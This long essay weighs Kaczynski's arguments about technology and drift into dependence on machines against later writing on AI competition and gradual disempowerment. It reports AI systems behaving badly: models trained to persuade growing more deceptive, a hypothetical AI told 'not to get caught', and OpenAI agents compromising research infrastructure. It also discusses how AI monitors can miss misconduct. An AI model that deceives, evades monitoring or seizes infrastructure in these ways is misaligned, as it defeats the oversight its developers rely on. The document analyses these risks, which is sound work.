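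This last point is an example of a general claim in paragraph 128. Each new technology looks desirable on its own, and he wrote that it would have been absurd to resist the telephone. But he argued that all the advances together have put the ordinary person's fate in the hands of politicians, executives and anonymous technicians. He compared this to a man whose more powerful neighbour keeps demanding some of his land. They compromise each time on half of what the neighbour asked for, until the neighbour owns all of it.

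He explained the process most clearly with the motor car (127). A man on foot could once go where he liked, at his own pace, without obeying any traffic rules. The first cars did not reduce his freedom, since nobody had to buy one, and those who did could travel faster and farther. As cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them, and drivers took on licences, tests, insurance, repairs and monthly payments. Homes, workplaces and shops moved so far apart that most people could no longer walk between them. They had to drive or rely on public transport, which gave them even less control over their movements. Even when walking, people had to keep stopping at lights that were there mainly for the traffic. A new technology may arrive as an option and then change society until people have to use it.

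Kaczynski was right that other people's purchases can make life without a technology impractical, even if nobody is forced to buy it. Defenders of technology often overlook this. But his example of the car shows the limits of individual choice, and people can also choose together. In the early 1970s, when cars were killing hundreds of Dutch children a year, protesters demanded safer streets. Dutch cities went on to rebuild many of their roads for bicycles, and people in the Netherlands now cycle for more than a quarter of their trips. They still own about one car for every two people, but they have recovered an option that the car had taken away, which should hardly be possible on Kaczynski's account.

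He gave several reasons why such recoveries would fail (129 to 133). People and whole economies come to depend on each invention, so they can replace it only with something more advanced. Freedom is threatened in so many ways at once that people become discouraged. Scientists' opponents tire first because they work only to prevent a loss, while scientists work for rewards. Above all, inventions outlast laws and customs, which eventually break down.

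Kaczynski overstates the contrast between fragile laws and permanent inventions. No airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since Concorde retired in 2003. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that people could partly "uninvent" even nuclear weapons, because making them takes practical skills that documents don't fully record and that engineers lose without practice. Permanence is also an odd standard for a law, since a ban that lasted two hundred years before failing would protect about eight generations.

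### Why he thought no government could steer

In the first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski tried to show more generally that no society can rationally control its own development. He listed plans that had failed or had unintended effects. The Athenian lawgiver Solon abolished a kind of serfdom, and the Athenians replaced the lost labour with slaves from abroad. Prohibition cut American drinking by well over half but also made organised crime rich. Such examples can't show that plans always fail, and one could easily list successes. For example, the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War, had wiped out the disease by 1980.

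He also argued from chaos theory. Starting from a number *x*₀ between 0 and 1, the rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ), with *A* = 3.7, generates a sequence of numbers. The rule is simple and involves no chance, but two sequences that start from almost the same number soon have nothing in common. Predicting twice as many terms requires knowing the starting number to about twice as many decimal places. Kaczynski thought it safe to assume that some parts of a modern society behave like this. Better computers would not solve the problem, because they would be part of the society and add to the complexity that makes it hard to predict.

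Kaczynski recognized that people might be able to steer a society even if they couldn't predict its long-term course. The driver of a car on a rough hillside can't predict its whole path, but he can avoid the worst bumps if he knows roughly what will happen when he turns the wheel. A government might likewise steer by making frequent small corrections. Kaczynski argued that politics would prevent this. People disagree about where they want to go, and even when they agree, each of them gains by leaving the effort to others, which is why hardly anyone pays taxes voluntarily. He also argued that leaders have less power than they seem to, quoting Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed. Even a wise dictator, he thought, would need an endless line of equally wise successors who shared his values.

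These difficulties mainly affect someone who wants to direct a whole society towards a single ideal for centuries. Reformers usually want much less. A government can take lead out of petrol without predicting the next century, and Kaczynski granted that economists can influence inflation and unemployment in the short term. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that competition will defeat even modest attempts at restraint.

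### Self-propagating systems

He made that claim in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011), an essay that became the book's second chapter. He defined a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation. It may do this by growing larger or more powerful, or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Organisms are the obvious example, but he also counted beehives, companies, states, political parties and subcultures. Nobody in the system has to intend this, just as bees don't intend to propagate their hive.

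Kaczynski argued that natural selection works on all such systems, because those best suited to survive and spread tend to do so. He admitted that this was a tautology and that he could not prove the seven propositions he put forward with it. His main illustration is a forest shared by several small kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more food, feed more people and raise a larger army. A kingdom that spares its trees out of concern for the future becomes weaker than its neighbours, and they eliminate it. Soon only the reckless kingdoms are left, and they all collapse after cutting down the forest. Even if the kings foresee this, those who act on their foresight are eliminated first. Kaczynski concluded that, in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little or no regard for the long term.

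Kaczynski then applies the forest example to the whole planet. Systems come to depend on the conditions around them, because a group that prepares for a breakdown uses up resources that its rivals can put into competing. The area a group can operate over depends mainly on the speed of transport and communication. When messages took weeks to arrive, a reckless kingdom ruined its own region while people elsewhere carried on. Now that messages take seconds, states and companies can operate all over the world. The stronger ones eliminate or subdue the weaker until a few giants hold most of the power. These giants compete everywhere at once, using modern technology, and no region escapes the damage.

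Kaczynski thought this competition would almost certainly push the climate, the oceans and the atmosphere beyond the limits within which complex life evolved. In his view, perhaps only bacteria, algae and other very simple organisms would survive. He also borrowed an idea from the study of industrial accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow had made well known in the 1980s. According to this idea, disasters are most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly linked, where a failure in one part quickly spreads to the others. Kaczynski argued that fast communication had made the world such a system.

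Kaczynski considered the objection that one power might defeat all the others, or that the leading powers might agree to stop competing destructively. He gave three reasons why such a peace would not last. The world would still be complex and tightly linked. Without an outside enemy, the parts of the ruling system would turn on one another, as Benjamin Franklin had observed political parties doing once they got what they wanted. New groups would also keep arising and learning to avoid suppression, as drug cartels and hackers do.

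Another objection is that the cells of a mammal's body compete very little, so the parts of a world system might also come to cooperate. Kaczynski replied that mammals evolved through millions of rounds of selection among millions of individuals. There are only dozens or hundreds of global powers, he argued, and the failure of one may bring down the rest before selection has produced anything as stable as a mammal's body.

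That reply also weakens his own theory. If there are too few global powers for selection to make them cooperative, there may also be too few for it to make them reliably ruthless. He could answer that these powers grew out of smaller groups that had already survived fierce competition.

The forest example works only if restraint puts a kingdom at an immediate disadvantage, the damage comes much later, and the kingdoms can't make an agreement and keep it. Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, which Kaczynski cited on the deforestation of the ancient Maya, also describes Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, whose governments protected and replanted forests that earlier generations had stripped. The shoguns had ended the wars between Japan's lords and kept most foreigners out, so the case supports his view that competition causes the damage. But the lords did not return to open war for some 250 years, much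 longer than one would expect from his account of how rival factions behave once they face no outside threat.

### His reply to Kurzweil

Kaczynski used the same theory against Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that progress will soon become explosive and let people merge with machines and live as long as they like. They disagreed, for example, about why astronomers have never detected a signal from another civilisation. Kurzweil thought it incredible that a large number of civilisations had all destroyed themselves. Kaczynski answered that this would be incredible only if they had done so by chance, and that competition between self-propagating systems might destroy every technological civilisation in the same way. His reply is fair, but the lack of signals is weak evidence for his theory, because there may be very few civilisations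 to detect. Kaczynski himself called the usual estimates of their number wildly overoptimistic.

Later in the same chapter, in *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski (2016) discussed the hope of immortality held by Kurzweil and like-minded people, whom he called "the techies". They hope to preserve the human body, combine it with machines, or copy the mind into a computer. Kaczynski was willing to assume that all of this would become feasible, but objected that people do not get everything that is feasible. He argued that the world could already feed, house and protect everyone, but that states and companies help people mostly when they gain by it. They would keep someone alive for a thousand years only if that person remained more useful, relative to cost, than any machine. A hybrid of human and machine would lose its human parts one by one as cheaper artificial parts became available, and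 would also lose love, compassion and the desire for freedom if these got in the way. He added that most species die out without leaving descendants, and do so faster when their surroundings change quickly, so if Kurzweil was right about accelerating progress, the new beings could expect short lives.

The point about feasibility is a good one, even if one rejects the rest of his theory. Kaczynski also described the techies' beliefs as a religion, "Technianity", with the Singularity as its Judgement Day and the techies as its elect. The comparison may help to explain why the beliefs are attractive, but it doesn't show that they are false, and a critic could make much the same comparison about belief in a revolution that ends industrial society.

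In a note, Kaczynski wrote that he had little doubt machines with greater general intelligence than humans were technically possible. But he seriously doubted that the leading self-propagating systems would ever need them, and therefore that anyone would spend enough to build them. Technology companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying. Although he doubted this would happen, his own theory explains it, since no company wants its rivals to build such machines first.

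### Moloch, and natural selection among AIs

In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski also scoffed at the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make sure AI would be friendly to humans. He thought rival groups would develop technology only to gain an advantage over one another. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders now fear much the same thing and call for a halt to the AI race.

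Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known account of this fear in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where it stands for whatever makes people build a civilisation that they hate. Alexander collected cases in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value. Once one does so, the others have to follow or lose. For example, if some fish farmers save money by not filtering their waste, the rest can't afford to keep filtering theirs, and the lake becomes polluted for everyone. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination had so far kept this competition from destroying everything people care about, and that technology would weaken all three.

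A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, connects the essay with an experiment by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The audiences were themselves language models, so the figures are weak evidence about real markets. But the experiment shows that selecting for immediate success can make AI less honest even when nobody wants that.

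Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the evolutionary argument in more detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He drew on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He imagines one company that instructs its AI never to break the law and another that instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will usually make more money, and other companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published later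 in 2023, repeats the argument and warns that people may hand over control to AIs in ways they can't reverse.

All three writers describe competition that produces results none of the competitors wants. They also think good intentions offer little protection, because less scrupulous rivals will replace those who act on them. Hendrycks gives a military version of the forest kingdoms, in which generals who are certain to lose a war without autonomous weapons might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them.

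Kaczynski, Alexander and Hendrycks disagree about the remedy. Alexander hoped that people might one day build a superintelligence that shared human values and could end such competition. Hendrycks recommends safety research, regulation and cooperation between governments, and suggests that groups of AIs could restrain any single AI that tried to seize power. Kaczynski would have expected all of these arrangements to break up from within. Hendrycks recognizes this danger and gives many examples of parts that work against the whole, from government departments to gut bacteria, but he thinks people who understand the process can resist it.

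There is no good evidence that Kaczynski influenced Alexander or Hendrycks. Kaczynski's essay was online before Alexander wrote, but Alexander named his reading that month as Ginsberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the reactionary writer Nick Land. Hendrycks cites many biologists, economists and AI researchers, but not Kaczynski. They could also have found the idea elsewhere. Samuel Butler wrote about evolution among machines in 1863, and Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition might eliminate the kinds of life people value unless a single power controlled it. Several people seem to have reached a similar conclusion separately, as with the manifesto's echoes of Mumford and Goodman.

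Some objections apply to all three. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on another blog, complains that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that cooperation can win if they are even slightly less selfish. A more specific problem for Hendrycks is that people do much of the selecting among AIs. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and customers might likewise prefer AIs that do as they ask. Hendrycks answers that an AI can also spread by merely seeming useful, and that people get worse at telling the difference as AIs come to know more than people do.

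### Technologies that governments restrained

In the 2011 essay, Kaczynski wrongly claimed that "no limitation has been placed on development of powerful but dangerous technologies".

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production of these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

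Kaczynski had allowed for success of this kind in the manifesto, because he thought practical considerations might force the system to solve environmental problems. But it fits badly with his later theory, which implies that competing companies and states would ignore a danger decades away. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so giving up the old gases cost them little. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so ignoring the danger put a country at a disadvantage.

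Biological weapons are a harder test, because states might want them for war. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Kaczynski's theory predicts this sort of cheating, but it also predicts that the cheat will defeat the rival that holds back, which did not happen. The United States did not resume making the weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed. However, the Americans still had nuclear weapons, and generals had long doubted that disease was much use in battle, so they gave up less than it might seem.

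Human cloning is the closest case to what Kaczynski wrote about, because he used genetic engineering as his example when arguing that no ban would hold. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and no case has been confirmed. People opposed it largely for the sake of human dignity, so the bans can't be explained simply as the system protecting itself. But hardly anyone stands to gain much from a cloned baby. Editing the genes of embryos has more obvious uses, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had done it, in the hope of making twin girls resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Kaczynski could say that the restrictions had begun to fail, as he predicted. He could also say that any ban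 still in force just hasn't failed yet, a claim that no evidence could refute.

A technology that offers a great advantage should be the hardest to restrain, and nuclear weapons offer a very great advantage. *Anti-Tech Revolution* calls the effort to spread peaceful nuclear technology while preventing the spread of the weapons a "fiasco", whereas Hendrycks considers non-proliferation a success because it stopped several countries from getting the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Hendrycks is closer to the truth so far, although the countries that already had large arsenals have kept them.

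These cases disprove the claim that nobody can restrain a technology. They also suggest that restraint is easier when a substitute exists, when cheating brings little reward, or when others can detect cheating. Advanced AI could bring enormous rewards and has no obvious substitute. But only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and they need huge data centres that are difficult to hide.

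One AI company could achieve little by putting off training its next model for a few weeks, because its rivals could carry on with theirs. In the same way, a kingdom that briefly stops felling trees doesn't save much of the forest while its neighbours keep cutting. A longer pause might achieve more if all the leading developers kept to it. Hendrycks recommends cooperation on that scale, but Kaczynski thought it could not last.

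### If no one can steer, how could revolutionaries?

Jacobi, a former associate of Kaczynski and an opponent of industrial society, objected that if nobody can direct a society's development, it is hard to see how a revolutionary movement could. He considered the argument against rational control irrefutable, so he found the later chapters of the book naive. He pointed out that Kaczynski's plan needs people who will put aside their own interests, follow abstract rules for years, keep out anyone who might distort the cause, and then act at the right moment. A movement is itself a complex system, and Kaczynski accepted that every radical movement becomes corrupt once it has great power and its founders are gone.

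Kaczynski's partial answer was that wrecking something takes much less control than steering it. He wanted revolutionaries to choose an aim with irreversible consequences, so that they would have nothing to manage afterwards. He also noted that people can usually predict a plan's failure more confidently than its success. Someone can therefore consistently believe both that no one can guide industrial society and that a determined group might bring it down.

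But he wanted to bring down the technological system for the sake of freedom, and his own principles give reason to doubt that its collapse would bring freedom. If nobody can foresee the results of a very large change, he could not know whether the survivors would live in small independent bands or under warlords and slave-owners. His theory of selection suggests the second outcome is more likely, since a group that kept or rebuilt some machines would have an advantage over groups without them.

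In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen suggests that Kaczynski need not have believed the revolutionaries would succeed. He may have thought that any bombed-out world, whatever suffering it took to get there, would be better than any future technological civilisation. This reading would remove the contradiction, but only for someone who already shares his view that almost nothing could be worse than industrial society.

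## Drifting into dependence on machines that decide

Most of the manifesto concerns technology that already existed in 1995. In paragraph 171, Kaczynski supposed that industrial society would survive the next several decades and overcome its troubles, and asked what it would then be like. Part of his answer is a short argument that people could come to depend on intelligent machines so completely that the machines would in effect be in charge. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted this argument in 2000.

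### How the machines would come to be in charge

In paragraph 172, Kaczynski supposed, without arguing that it would happen, that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people, and that large, organised systems of these machines do all the work. Either people would then let the machines make all their own decisions, or some people would keep control of them. He expected those people to be a tiny elite with no further use for everyone else. In paragraph 175, he described what he expected if such machines were not built.

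If the machines made all their own decisions, he thought nobody could guess what they would do, so the human race would be at their mercy (173). One might object that people would never be foolish enough to let this happen. Kaczynski replied with an argument that has six steps:

1. Society and its problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. Decisions made by machines come to have better results than decisions made by people.
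3. People therefore let machines make more and more of their decisions.
4. In time, the decisions that keep society running become so complex that no human being can make them intelligently.
5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.
6. The machines are therefore in effective control.

Kaczynski argued that people could drift into dependence on machines without ever deciding to put them in charge. He wrote that he was not suggesting people would hand over power voluntarily, or that the machines would deliberately seize it. People could vote against a proposal to hand over power, or watch for signs that machines were plotting to take it, but a gradual drift gives them no such occasion to object. A hospital might let software assign its beds because patients then wait less, and a few years later let it decide which wards to close because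 its forecasts have been good. Each choice is sensible, and the hospital could reverse either one soon after making it. Kaczynski described the motor car similarly, as an option that became a necessity.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also distinguishes drift from a planned handover in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He thinks people could in principle accept and prepare for losing control of the future, though he considers a good outcome very hard to arrange. He thinks their chances are especially bad if they lose control without meaning to.

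Kaczynski presented control by machines and control by an elite as alternatives, but his argument suggests that the second could turn into the first. If decisions become too complex for human beings, they become too complex for the elite as well. He never explained why the elite would avoid the dependence on machines that everyone else drifts into, and recent writers on AI disagree about whether it would.

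### Butler and Wiener

The idea was old by 1995. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a newspaper there that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day, and that more and more of them spent their lives tending machines. He called, perhaps not seriously, for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, that proved people's servitude had begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional philosopher supposes that humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost all its machines at once, including knives and clothes. Kaczynski makes the same point about switching the machines off, but the example also shows a weakness in that point. People can need something to survive without being governed by it, as people in a cold country need coats.

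Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that a machine able to learn and decide would not have to make the decisions people would have made, or ones they could accept. In a 1960 *Science* article, he argued that people could lose control simply by being too slow. They might be able to understand everything a machine did, but only long after it had acted, when their criticism could make no difference. Unlike Kaczynski's argument, this one does not depend on decisions becoming too complex for people to make.

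### What *Gradual Disempowerment* adds

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent version of the idea. Like Kaczynski, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control without any AI trying to seize it. But they worry that the economy, culture and the state would stop needing people, while Kaczynski worried that people would become dependent on machines.

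Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions have always needed human work and thought to run. This need is the more important reason in their view, though people rarely notice it because it has always been there, and AI could remove it.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but influence a shrinking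 share of the economy, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The argument about culture draws on the study of how ideas spread. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them, which has limited the harm ideologies can do. If AI systems could produce ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could thrive no matter how badly it served people. The argument's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models later reproduced the character. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models could reproduce it so easily.

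States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on the profits of AI to today's oil states, whose rulers depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. AI could also help the police stop protests before they began.

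A government could respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them. Their point that a remedy in one part of society might weaken people's position in another is probably the most useful thing the newer work adds to Kaczynski's paragraph.

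Kulveit and colleagues also explain how people might lose the ability to make important decisions even if the decisions got no harder. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, students have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to train workers in it. Human skill may then decline before AI is good enough to replace it.

Other writers have applied the idea to particular settings. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will leave more decisions about their own lives to AI, until deciding for themselves seems irrational because they would do worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that armed forces may look irresponsible if they don't adopt superior AI, though adopting it could make their operations too opaque for people to oversee. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots,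 expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, much important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it. However, the study does not count all deference to AI as a loss of power, since a person who follows good advice may get more of what he wants.

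### What the critics deny

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that hardly anyone in these scenarios fights back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include many processes that reinforce the loss of human influence but none that would slow it. In his view, people interpret a new technology, quarrel over it and organise against it, so the trend may split, stop or reverse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause more upheaval than the AI itself.

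This objection is stronger against Kaczynski, whose paragraph mentions no opposition, although he spent much of the manifesto trying to encourage it. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reason to expect a struggle, but he does not show that the people resisting would win.

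Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that everyone would lose power. He accepts that wages may vanish, but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned. Most people might have very little power, but the heads of a few governments and AI companies would keep theirs. Davidson assumes that developers will have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. These leaders could then ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that such drift is about a tenth as likely to disempower everyone as AI is to cause either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe through misalignment.

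Kaczynski's distinction between control by machines and control by an elite is relevant here again, and Davidson expects the elite to keep control. A possible reply is that people can own something or hold an office without having much real say. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King decides neither how much it collects nor how the government spends it. The comparison only partly supports the idea of drift, though, because English kings certainly noticed that they were losing power. They lost much of it in a civil war and a revolution, and one of them was executed.

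Davidson also sketches a version of gradual disempowerment that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, many companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful AI remains on sale, but most people don't want it and dismiss the warnings of those who use it. If leaders share this preference, access to honest advice won't protect them.

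He raises two further objections that apply to Kaczynski. One is that people can deal with a slow problem as it appears, when they will understand it better and have AI to help them. This assumes that they will still have the power to act, but according to the drift argument they would lose it. The other is that it could be a serious mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI if it is more competent than people and means them well. Kaczynski would have rejected this whatever the results, because people who gave up such decisions would not be free by his definition. Someone who cares mainly about results can accept Kaczynski's whole argument without alarm, as long as the machines keep deciding well.

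### Whether being indispensable means being in control

If the electricity failed for several months, a great many people in modern cities would die. Switching off the grid would be close to suicide in Kaczynski's sense, but the grid does not rule anyone. Engineers, companies and governments decide where the lines go, who pays and whom to disconnect. Dependence gives power to whoever makes such decisions. Russia had this power over countries that relied on its gas, and used it in 2022 by cutting deliveries. Kaczynski imagined machines that would make the decisions themselves, so his argument does not fail merely because people already depend on machines that don't govern them.

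He also wrote as if people who can't make a decision themselves can't overrule one either. A patient cannot decide where a surgeon should cut, but she can refuse the operation, ask for a second opinion and find out how many of the surgeon's patients survived. People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Kaczynski wrote about "the machines" as if they would all act together, but if several companies sold AI systems that could run a city's transport, the city could replace one with another without anybody going hungry.

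*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents own assets through a new kind of company. It responds to the objection that this would hasten disempowerment partly by saying that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But a vote is useful only if voters can tell whether things are going well and the officials they elect can still change what the machines do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more strictly than Kaczynski defined control. Under its definition, people must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. The first four steps of Kaczynski's argument concern the loss of influence. His only support for the claim that people could never regain it was that switching the machines off would be suicidal.

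Results are hard to judge when they take decades to appear, or when people rely on other machines to report them. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system, which checks what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further examination, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Most of what agents do is surely routine, and people at Anthropic still decide what the monitors should look for. But the reviewers know about the other conversations only through software, and a monitor that misses some kind of misconduct will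 not send them examples of it.

### How far one company has gone

OpenAI has published enough about its research to compare it with Kaczynski's six steps. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and a follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, in November.

Improving a model was complex work before agents did any of it. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at large scale, catch errors and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the improvement into the main model. A failure at any step can delay the others.

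Agents have become much better at parts of this work. In October they completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers changed what they delegated during these months, so some of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

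Delegation has grown even faster. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the working time of OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, and in October each researcher's agents averaged 5.7 working days per day. Kaczynski thought people would delegate because machines got better results. OpenAI's researchers delegate a great deal even though their agents fail at more than half of the tasks in both groups, presumably because a failed attempt takes little of a person's time. Drift could therefore start earlier than he assumed, before machines are better than people.

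So far, though, the researchers have mostly delegated work while still making the decisions themselves. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote between January and August, and OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. Researchers the company interviewed also criticised the agents' judgement, although one had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

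There are early signs that people are helping one another less with problems. Several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time on other improvements. This saves effort, but people who no longer explain a system to their colleagues may understand it less well. Winsome Marketing quotes an employee from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That sounds much like Kaczynski's fourth step on a small scale, though one employee's account is not much evidence about a whole company.

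OpenAI has shown that it can still switch some things off. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Neither step ruined the company. But researchers could carry on with other work, so the pause was much easier than going without agents altogether. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months with the most advanced agents. Losing agents would evidently be a serious setback for these people, but it would be far from suicidal.

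In August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent, but work on other models grew enough to make up about 85 per cent of the loss. This suggests that restricting a single system may do little to reduce an organisation's reliance on AI.

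OpenAI in late 2026 has therefore delegated a lot to agents. Its staff show faint signs of losing skill, but they can still make the important decisions. For them to lose that ability, OpenAI would have to let agents choose which research to pursue, and then let them judge whether the choice had been a good one. The staff would probably have good reasons for each change. They might notice what they had lost only when they disagreed with the agents about something important and no one could tell who was right.

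### Keeping skills, and getting them back

People can lose skills they hand to machines. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths 28 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have looked less carefully once they had got used to AI's help, but the study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may also have changed.

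Research on pilots suggests that people lose some skills faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that they could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble tracking their position without a computerised map, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If that holds more widely, it strengthens the worry about drifting into dependence, because people most need judgement when a machine goes wrong.

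Using AI need not make people ignorant. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent and found that success depended on how well they understood the problem they wanted to solve, whether or not they had trained as programmers. So knowledge of a subject currently helps people use agents well. That may change, and Kaczynski's starting assumption, that machines do everything better than people, implies that it eventually will.

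People can also recover a skill on purpose. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites made it seem unnecessary. It began teaching them again in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with the satellites. Some people still knew the method, and it still worked. Recovering old skills might be harder in an AI-run economy, which could change so much in twenty years that those skills no longer fitted it.

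Organisations can sometimes keep a system simple or slow enough for people to manage. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs sold to one another. An exchange's safety mechanism halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later extended automatic halts to individual shares. Traders give up a little speed for this protection. Kaczynski assumed that problems would keep getting more complex, but machines create some of that complexity, and people can refuse to allow it.

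Dependence also doesn't have to end overnight. The European Union got about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021 and less than 20 per cent in 2024. It paid heavily for the change and relied largely on gas from elsewhere. The closest parallel is therefore replacing one company's AI with another's, and returning decisions to people would be harder. But a backup doesn't have to work as well as the system it replaces. If people could run hospitals, power stations and food deliveries badly for six months while engineers repaired or replaced the AI, switching it off would be a disaster but not suicide, and the machines would not be in control in Kaczynski's sense.

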